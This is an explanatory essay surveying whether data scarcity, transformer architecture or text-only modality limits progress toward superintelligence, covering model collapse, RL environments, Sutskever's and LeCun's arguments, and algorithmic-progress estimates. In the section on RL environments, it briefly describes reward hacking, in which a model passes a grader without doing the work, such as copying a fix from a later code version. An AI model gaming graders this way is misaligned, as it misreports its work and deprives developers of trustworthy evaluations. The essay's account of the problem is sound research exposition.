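Training on the same text for up to four passes works almost as well as training on new text, but returns fall very fast after about sixteen passes. The formula implies that no amount of repetition can make a text worth more than new text sixteen times as long. Actual results can be worse. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for 44 passes, some began to lose accuracy partway through. They also found that as compute grows, developers short of data should increase the number of passes a little faster than the number of parameters. In a test with 25 billion different tokens, a model designed this way achieved a lower loss than the model Chinchilla's rule recommended, with 27 per cent fewer parameters.

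The limit of sixteen comes from small models that predict text from left to right, and may not hold for other designs. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same framework to study diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same sentence gives the model a new prediction task. These models gain more from repeated data than left-to-right models do, which suggests that how severe a data shortage is depends partly on how a model learns. But with any design, repeating data can't improve the examples or add skills that the data lacks.

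### Whether human records set a ceiling

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Rich Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data can't produce superhuman ability by itself. In fields such as mathematics, programming and science, they write, models have used up most of the best human data or soon will, and the most valuable new discoveries aren't in the data because nobody has made them yet. Silver and Sutton want future systems to learn mainly by acting and observing the results, with rewards based on real consequences, such as the measured strength of a new material.

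The argument that data is the limit fits how language models train. A model that learns to predict human text gets its lowest loss by matching the probabilities of what people write. If it assigns a higher probability to a better answer that people rarely give, its loss goes up. Developers can have people rate the model's answers instead, but the raters usually judge a plan before anyone has tried it. If they fail to see a good plan's merits, they give it a low score, and training steers the model away from it.

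DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how a system can avoid this problem. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without any human games. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of the final result. A search program uses these to explore promising continuations, and works out improved move probabilities, π. AlphaZero then plays a game against itself and records the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small term that discourages large parameters, training minimizes

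(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part teaches the network to predict who will win. The second teaches it to immediately suggest the moves that the search took longer to find. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training but needed thousands of chips and millions of games.

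An earlier DeepMind experiment with AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, compares human data with experience more directly. The researchers trained one network on human experts' games and another of the same design through self-play. The network trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. This is strong evidence that imitation can hold a system back, at least in Go.

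Go is unusually well suited to self-play because its rules are exact, games take very little compute to simulate, and the winner is always clear. Most real tasks lack at least one of these advantages. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's study of self-driving cars, which also learned from their own experience. Progress on these cars has taken decades because safety and practical concerns limit how quickly a car can try things and learn from the results.

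Human records may also contain more than any human has learned from them. A system that absorbed all of science could connect results from fields whose researchers never read each other's work. It could also become an expert in every subject, which no person has done. Data from people might therefore take a system well beyond any individual. Superintelligence is a much higher standard, though, because large organizations can also combine the knowledge of many specialists.

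### When models write their own training data

Models can produce text far faster than people. OpenAI alone was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Text like this is synthetic data, meaning training data that models or simulators produce. But a model trained on another model's output also learns the other model's mistakes.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. The output got steadily worse. In one example, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation.

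Collapse of this kind begins with the loss of rare material. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a particular fact. A random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If it does, a model trained only on that sample won't learn the fact, and later generations trained only on that model's output can't recover it. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation's training set.

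Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined this difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In one design, generated data replaced all the earlier data, as in Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment. In the other, each new model trained on the original data plus all the data earlier models had generated. The language models got worse when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated. Experiments with models that generate images and molecular structures gave similar results.

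They also proved the result for linear regression, the simplest form of model fitting. Let e be the error of the first model, which trains on real data. After n generations with replacement, the error is n × e. With accumulation, it never exceeds

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = e × π²/6 ≈ 1.64e

Replacing the data with each generation produces twenty times the original error after twenty generations. If the data accumulates instead, the error stays below 1.65 times the original however many generations follow, because each new batch of mistakes makes up a smaller share of the collection.

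Accumulation is the more realistic design, since human writing stays on the web when a model adds a page. If developers keep their older data, accumulation makes collapse much less likely. However, both studies used small language models, and avoiding collapse is only a minimum requirement. In the regression result, accumulating data limits how far the error can grow but never reduces it below e. Synthetic data can produce a better model only if something makes that data better than the model's ordinary output.

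### Practice with checkable answers

Developers can improve generated data by checking it. Suppose a model solves a set of programming problems in one attempt out of ten. If a developer generates a hundred attempts at each problem and keeps only the programs that pass its tests, the resulting training set is much more reliable than the model that wrote it. The tests add information that the model did not have. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers. During training, the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts at these problems.

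Developers now do this through reinforcement-learning environments, each with a task, a set of actions and an automatic grader. For example, a model might search a copy of a holiday rental site for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on certain dates. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, interviewed 18 people who build these environments or work at AI companies. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to create, though copying a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

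Good environments are hard to make in large numbers. A model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several people in the industry told Barber and Denain that they wanted models to solve a new task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. The grader also has to resist reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the work. For instance, a model asked to fix a program may copy the solution from a later version of the code. Interviewees said their main difficulty was maintaining quality as production grew. Environments can produce vast amounts of data, but they largely replace a shortage of data with a shortage of well-designed tasks and reliable graders.

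Skills learned in one environment may not help much elsewhere. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others, and Forethought also judges that generalization from reinforcement learning remains fairly limited. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics improved little in other fields. Huan and colleagues then trained versions of one Qwen3 model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning improved its results in other fields too, whereas training it to imitate worked solutions often made it forget general skills. So transfer depends on the training method as well as the subject, but this comparison covered only one model.

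It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The training improved their first attempts, but the original models solved as many problems or more when they had hundreds of attempts at each. But in *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original had failed at every attempt. Together, the studies suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, but that short training runs may mostly bring out what it has already learned.

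In mathematics, at least, AI systems have gone beyond what humans had already recorded. Genewein and colleagues point to hundreds of AI-generated papers in 2026, many with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Few other fields have such reliable ways to check results. These papers weaken the claim that a system that starts from human text can never discover anything new, but they provide much less evidence about subjects where no program can tell whether an answer is right.

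### A friction or a block

Genewein and colleagues give several reasons why the data shortage may only slow progress, not stop it. One is that a model can use extra compute at decision time to improve its answers, and developers can then train the next model on them, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its own search. Millions of users would supply a steady flow of problems, including some just beyond what current models can do. Simulators can also generate data, and faster computers can run more of them. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, for example, learned from a huge set of automatically generated tasks in simulated worlds. They argue that if progress comes mainly from growing compute, developers can use part of that compute to make data at a similar pace.

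Companies could also spend much more on data. Transformer reports that they now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, but tens of billions on compute. More spending should help with quantity, and often with quality, but coverage is harder to buy when nobody has recorded the relevant skill. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, told Transformer that much of what AI researchers know is unwritten or depends on studies that nobody has done. Experts can also be scarce. The head of one company that builds environments said of the specialists who test systems by attacking them that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

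Forethought is more optimistic about collecting missing skills. It calculates that if a thousand people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, developers would have about 300 years of recorded experience in each one. This would be expensive but possible, though some employers would refuse to share their data. Transformer reports that the recordings are also likely to be too unstructured to use directly, and current models would need far more examples than a human apprentice does.

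The case that data is only a friction is strongest where a simulator or an automatic test can judge the result. Elsewhere, it depends on solving the evaluation problem, which Genewein and colleagues list as a separate bottleneck. Developers would need a fast and reliable way to recognize work better than any human's across many kinds of task, and nobody has one yet. A computer can check a formal proof in any branch of mathematics, however original the idea behind it. But to judge an economic policy or a long research programme, developers would have to rely on human opinion, with the limits Silver and Sutton describe, or wait years for the outcome.

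## The case that architecture and learning methods are the limit

Text is scarce only because today's models need so much of it. People encounter about 200 million words by adulthood, and a model that learned as efficiently would never come close to using up the text on the web. Researchers who think the limit is how models are built or how they learn therefore see the data shortage as a symptom. They think today's models learn too little from each example, apply what they have learned unreliably in new situations, and learn nothing lasting after release.

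### What a transformer does

To process the sentence "The ladder did not fit in the van because it was too long", a transformer first converts every token into a vector, a list that often contains thousands of numbers. It also keeps track of each token's position.

The next step, attention, passes information between tokens. From each token's vector the model computes three more, a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents what information would be useful at that position, the key represents what a token has to offer, and the value carries the information itself. To update the vector for "long", the model compares its query with the key of each token so far, which gives every token a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then adds the values to the vector for "long" in those proportions. In symbols:

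attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. If "ladder" scores 2, "van" scores 1 and the other words are ignored, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The vector for "long" then draws more from "ladder" than from "van".

A small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. Attention and this network make up one layer, and a large model has dozens of layers, each with its own parameters. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

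Many earlier language models used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can access every earlier token directly. During training, it can also process all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits modern chips. But the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the passage's length, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many.

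None of these steps changes a parameter, so the network is the same after a conversation as before it. The steps alone don't show whether a transformer must learn slowly or generalize badly, because how fast it learns and how well it generalizes also depend on training.

### Design, training or frozen parameters

People who doubt that current models can lead to superintelligence may have any of three objections. Some object to the design of the network. They think no realistic training method could find parameter values that would give a transformer the missing abilities. Yann LeCun, for instance, has proposed an architecture that predicts abstract descriptions of what happens next instead of words. Others object to the training method. They think suitable parameter values exist, but that predicting text and rewarding successful attempts either miss them or need far too much data to find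 them. Someone could also object only to freezing the parameters after training, because no amount of earlier training can replace learning during use. A transformer's parameters don't have to be frozen, since the training procedure could keep adjusting them.

In the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) accepts that scale has produced models that cover a very wide range of tasks, but thinks it has contributed almost nothing towards systems that can change their own structure. A transformer with 70 billion parameters stays a transformer even when a decision tree, a simple branching set of rules, would suit the problem better. This is true, but it doesn't show a limit on what the whole system can do, because a model that writes code can build a decision tree and run it.

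### Sutskever's case

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist at OpenAI who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, objects mainly to the training method. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he argued that the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever begins with the gap between models' test results and their performance in everyday use. A model may solve very hard problems, yet introduce a second bug when a programmer asks it to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects one cause is that developers design their reinforcement-learning tasks with the public tests in mind. This would do little harm if models generalized well, because practice for a test would also improve related work. He compares two students of competitive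 programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first.

People are also much more sample-efficient than AI models, meaning they need less data to reach a given level of skill. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people much of what they need for seeing and moving. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. This suggests to him that humans have a better way of learning.

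The comparison depends on whether earlier learning is counted. The teenager brings sixteen years of seeing and moving to the first driving lesson, and a trained language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. But if all earlier learning is counted, the model needs vastly more data than the person. In his essay on the subject, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. If he is right, models have gained many skills without becoming much better at learning.

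Part of what is missing may be a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is in. AlphaZero's estimate v of who will win a game is one example. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for language models, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before a grader scores its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A good value function could give a failing approach a low estimate after a thousand steps, and the model could learn from that immediately. Sutskever suspects that emotions do something similar for people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and still did well on tests, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever thinks a value function would make learning faster but would not make anything new possible, so it is only part of his answer.

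Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but won't discuss them publicly, so nobody outside his company can test them. He presents no measurements. He also concedes that human neurons may do more computing than people think. If they do, learning as well as a person might take much more compute, and he would disagree less with supporters of scaling.

In the interview, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified two days after its first report that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. Many people had taken his earlier remarks to mean that progress would stop.

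His example of the two bugs already looks dated. Genewein and colleagues list achievements of recent systems, including the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A system that kept reintroducing old bugs could hardly have done that. The result doesn't settle the argument about generalization, though, because programming is one of the skills that developers train models on most heavily, and the student with 10,000 hours of practice would also do well at it. A better test would give people and models the same few examples of a skill new to both.

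### Learning after release

Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" has given researchers the wrong goal. It suggests a finished system that can already do every job, and by that standard a human is not an AGI either. People lack most of the knowledge those jobs require and learn what each job needs. He would aim for something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a system that knows fairly little at first but can learn any profession on the job.

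Patel extends this idea to copies of one model that learn different jobs and then merge what they have learned. The result would be a single model that could do every job in the economy, which he argues would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own learning algorithm. Continual learning would therefore offer a route to superintelligence that frozen models lack. He also points out that a new recruit to Sutskever's company probably becomes useful within about six months. A frozen model deployed there for the same period would still have its original parameters.

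A model's context can make up for some of this. Harnesses can save notes and look up old documents, but a million-token window holds only about 750,000 words. A person who takes in 200 million words over eighteen years takes in that many in less than a month. Developers can also train their next model on records of past work, so models can still learn from deployment. But a correction may take months to reach the model, and many companies won't let their private records be used for training.

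The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters serve many skills, so changing them for a new task may make the model worse at an old one. The architecture can't be the only cause, because in Huan and colleagues' experiments, how much one Qwen3 model forgot depended on the training method. Ordinary work is also rarely graded, so a system that learned from every conversation would learn from users' mistakes too, unless it could reliably tell which experiences were worth keeping.

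### What happens when researchers change the design

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of how different designs improve with size. The team trained over 100 models in ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. Most were variants of the transformer, and a few used other methods such as convolutions, which combine each token with its neighbours. The team trained every model on the same web text, then on the same language tests.

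The plain transformer improved fastest as compute increased, although it was not always the best at a given size. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, scored 57.1 on a set of language-understanding tests called SuperGLUE, against 56.9 for the plain transformer. At the largest size, it scored 78.3 against 81.5. Going from about 220 million to 740 million parameters reduced prediction error by 8.4 per cent for the plain transformer but only 2.7 per cent for the Performer, a variant that avoids comparing every pair of tokens.

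A lower prediction error didn't always make a model more useful. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had a lower error with 739 million parameters than the plain transformer had with 223 million, but it scored 67.1 on the SuperGLUE benchmark, against the plain transformer's 74.0. In these 2022 experiments, every model took the same number of training steps regardless of size, which the Chinchilla experiments suggest is a poor way to scale. The ten alternative designs did not improve faster than the transformer, but the results don't rule out that another design could.

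A new design can lower the error by the same proportion at every scale, or it can make the error fall faster as compute grows. These effects are easy to confuse when researchers test only one scale. Suppose the baseline design has an avoidable error of 1.00, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this by 0.8. One new design has 10 per cent less error than the baseline at every scale. Another also starts at 1.00, but each tenfold increase multiplies its error by 0.75.

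| Compute | Baseline | 10 per cent lower error | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The design with 10 per cent less error has the same effect as using about three times as much compute at every scale. The steeper design has no advantage at the smallest scale, but it is equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute at 1,000 units and about 54 times as much at a million. A researcher who tested both designs only at the smallest scale would choose the first, even though the steeper one is better at 1,000 units and above.

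Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this difference in the history of language models. A 2024 study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues first removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, such as better ways of encoding a token's position, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Switching from an LSTM to a transformer with every improvement they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. The separate savings multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

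They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. The avoidable error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern transformers, so each tenfold increase in compute removed about 14 per cent of the LSTM's avoidable error and about 19 per cent of the transformer's. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a fairly high error and 29 times as much at a lower one. A transformer without four of the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, so those improvements hardly changed how quickly error fell as compute grew.

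Extending these lines to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a total saving of about 3,360 times. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's for a further factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. This is the best available evidence that architecture can change how much a developer gains from scale, and therefore that the case for scaling depends partly on having the right architecture.

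The total saving is much less certain than the difference in slopes because it depends on extrapolating to 2023 budgets, which are probably more than ten thousand times larger than any run in the study. Changing the gap between the slopes by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the measured results for small models fixed, would put the saving anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. Gundlach and colleagues also used an LSTM of the kind available in 2012 and left out later versions, so the experiment can't show how transformers compare with the newest alternatives. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs.

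### How fast algorithms improve, and how much of it is data

Algorithmic efficiency is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a yearly improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times, and Genewein and colleagues assume 3 times in their own forecast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at a central estimate of 6 times. They describe a model's capability C as:

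C = k log F + b

F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b covers everything else about how developers trained the model. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models. These families suit the estimate because the models within each one share their data and methods and differ mainly in size. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

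The method can't distinguish a better algorithm from better data, because both raise b. It also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the comparison between LSTMs and transformers contradicts. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing assumptions like these could change some estimates almost tenfold, and that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be improvement in data.

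In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text, from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, far less than the 44 you would get by multiplying the two separate gains.

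Carefully filtered text probably matters most for small models, because large ones have room to learn from poorer material too. The tests were also mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary prose, and different text might have led to better results on programming tests. Even so, the result makes it harder to treat falling compute requirements as proof that models have become better learners.

| Estimate | Yearly saving in compute | What it covers |
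|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Leading models, algorithms and data together |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | Language models, from a study of 2024 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 2012 to 2023, extended from small models, data excluded |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Small models, 2019 to 2025, recipes and data together |

Gundlach's study and Patel and Han's cover different periods, which helps explain why they appear to disagree about whether architecture or data matters more. Patel and Han begin with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their study starts after the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Both sets of results fit a history in which one change of architecture brought a very large gain, and better text then contributed more than further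 changes to the architecture.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three other estimates, all a factor of around 3 or 4 a year, that are similar only by coincidence. Two measure the cost of training, and the third measures the cost of running a finished model, which falls mainly because developers train small models to imitate larger ones.

### Extending the transformer or replacing it

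Genewein and colleagues treat continued scaling and a paradigm shift as separate pathways to superintelligence, although both could happen at once. Developers can improve parts of a paradigm while keeping its basic recipe, whereas a paradigm shift would change the recipe itself, as the transformer did when it displaced the LSTM.

Since 2017, developers have mostly extended the transformer. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from the literature that this roughly halves the compute required. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) adds two more recent examples. DeepSeek has adopted a new form of attention, and developers have begun to replace the usual optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, with one called Muon. Patel and Han also think that compute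 savings understate the value of this work, because many design changes were useful for keeping very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that tests on small models can't detect.

Developers can gain a lot without a new architecture, as reasoning models show. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same network as V3. Developers might similarly enable a transformer to retain what it learns by changing how they train and update it. This would answer the objections to training methods and frozen parameters with little change to the architecture.

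The history gives less support to the idea that small improvements will always be enough. Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many incremental changes, and a smaller share to breakthroughs like the transformer. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, however, the improvements after 2017 barely affected the slope, which suggests that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures. Even Genewein and colleagues think the current paradigm could reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

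Nobody knows how much compute it would take to find a replacement for the transformer. Patel asked Sutskever how a company with fifty ideas could tell which was the next transformer without the resources of its largest rivals. Sutskever replied that his company has enough compute for research, and that showing a new idea works doesn't require the largest possible run. He had noted earlier in the interview that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a better design may look unimpressive at small scale, so limits on compute could prevent researchers from recognizing it. But their own final experiments showed the steeper slope clearly and took only three days on eight older chips. A small company can find a promising slope by testing several sizes, though it would need a much larger run to learn whether the trend continues.

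## The case that modality is the limit

Yann LeCun also wants to replace today's language models, but mainly because he thinks text records too little of the physical world to teach a system how to act in it. LeCun won a Turing Award in 2018 and was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to build AI that learns from video and other sensor data.

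### What text leaves out

Writers rarely mention what their readers already know, such as how hard to grip an egg. Moore's example is a photograph of a finger pointing at one block in a tower, paired with the question of whether someone could remove that block without the tower falling. In 2022 he expected models trained on text and still images to do badly on such questions, because neither shows what happens when somebody touches the tower.

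LeCun's main evidence is that machines capable of ordinary physical tasks don't exist yet. In *World Models*, the slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) quotes him calling language models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". In October, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul that these models do well at coding and mathematics because the sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable.

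Arguments about modality often combine three claims: that seeing and acting give a system knowledge that text lacks, that they let it learn from fewer examples, and, most ambitiously, that understanding is impossible without them. The lack of household robots is fairly good evidence that current systems are missing physical knowledge or skill, although the cost and clumsiness of robot hands also hold robots back. It is weak evidence that understanding requires a body, because systems might learn the missing skill from video or simulators.

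### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun also compares how much data a child and a language model receive. His 2026 slides assume 30 trillion tokens of training text at 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying about 1 byte a second:

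16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The child has therefore received slightly more data than the model, through vision alone. Two years earlier, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, drew the same conclusion from very different numbers:

| | March 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
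| Total text | 0.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Bytes per second in each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual input | 11 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's input divided by text | about 50 | about 1.2 |

Most of the change comes from the tenfold cut in the assumed rate of each nerve fibre, and the rest from the larger amount of text. Even the new rate, 16 megabits a second for both eyes, may be too high, since other estimates range from about 1 to 10. The child's total is about a fifth smaller than the model's if the rate is 10 megabits a second, and less than a tenth of the model's if it is 1.

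A more basic objection is that raw bytes don't measure useful information. By LeCun's figures, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives about 7 billion bytes and learns almost nothing. A sentence giving the melting point of iron takes fewer than 100 bytes, and no child could learn that fact by looking around. Text is also repetitive. A loss of 1.9, about what the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts for a large model, corresponds to 2.7 bits per token, so a model that good could compress LeCun's 24 bits per token about ninefold. Video usually compresses much further, because most of each frame repeats the one before.

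LeCun accepts that video is redundant but replies that it is full of information about how the world works. He has a point, because a system that learns by prediction needs patterns, and pure noise has none. But his reply also makes the byte count almost irrelevant. Learning depends on which patterns the data contain and whether the learner can find them, and the byte count doesn't measure either of these.

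A comment on the essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, along with the images that leading models train on. People born blind receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they can learn to reason as well as anyone. This is strong evidence that intelligence doesn't require vision, but it doesn't rule out a need for some contact with the world, since blind people still hear, touch and move.

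The claim about efficiency is more plausible. Children learn to talk from far fewer words than language models are trained on, at most about 60 million by the age of five according to Frank (2023). Sight could explain part of this gap, because the word "cup" is much easier to learn while looking at a cup than from text alone. Moore cites research suggesting that young children at first need an object in the centre of their view to learn its name.

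### Predicting what matters instead of every pixel

LeCun doesn't think training a language model on video would be enough. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a system trained to minimize the squared error of each pixel does best by predicting the average, a faint ball in both places. The same averaging over a whole scene produces a blurry prediction.

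Modern video generators avoid the blur by choosing one possible future and drawing it in full. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun objects that they invent plausible details to fill in what they can't predict. Someone who drops a bottle of water knows it will fall and probably splash, but not where each drop will land, and rarely needs to know.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, s(x), and does the same for the later scene y. A second network, the predictor P, takes s(x) and an action a, such as a movement of a robot's arm, and estimates s(y). In its simplest form, training minimizes

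‖P(s(x), a) − s(y)‖²

The system never has to draw y. If nothing in the present scene helps predict the individual drops, the encoder can lower the error by leaving them out of s(y) and keeping the position of the bottle.

The encoder could also make its representations perfectly predictable by producing the same numbers for every scene, but those numbers would contain no information about the scene. Researchers call this collapse. One way to prevent it is to add a second term to the training objective that encourages varied representations. LeCun and Balestriero's version, SIGReg, pushes the representations of many scenes towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction, so they can't all be the same.

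A trained predictor of this kind is a world model, which LeCun defines as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system. A robot can use one to plan. It encodes a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions in the world model, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. For longer tasks, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of models. In his example of a trip from a New York office to Paris, the system uses a high-level model to plan reaching the airport and catching a plane, and a lower-level one to plan getting down to the street and finding a taxi.

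LeCun's position is therefore about training as well as modality. He advises researchers who want human-level AI to stop working on language models, give up generative models, and use planning instead of reinforcement learning wherever possible. But JEPA doesn't require giving up the transformer, since V-JEPA 2, a leading JEPA model for video, is built from transformers.

### What video-trained models can do

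The best support for JEPA comes from tests of physical common sense. Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, borrowed a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. They showed models pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and checked which produced the larger prediction error. In one impossible video, an object vanishes while hidden behind a screen. V-JEPA, which predicts representations, had the larger error on the impossible video 98 per cent of the time on one set of tests and between 60 and 70 per cent on two others. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that accept video, scored closer to chance. The comparison supports LeCun's choice of what to predict as much as his choice of modality, because the pixel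 models also learned from video.

Models did worse on IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complicated scenes that Meta researchers released in 2025. People judged the scenes almost perfectly, but most of the models scored about as well as guessing. These systems do have some physical knowledge, but it often fails when scenes get more complicated.

Assran and colleagues (2025) trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings so that it could learn the effects of actions. They used it to control arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. Given pictures of the goal, the arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. This is good evidence that training on video can reduce the practice a robot needs, though the tasks were simple and the results depended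 on the camera's position.

V-JEPA 2 also weakens LeCun's comparison with a child. It trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it remains far behind a child at handling objects. Adding vision isn't enough to match human efficiency. Children also choose where to look, handle things, and inherit a brain that evolved for these tasks.

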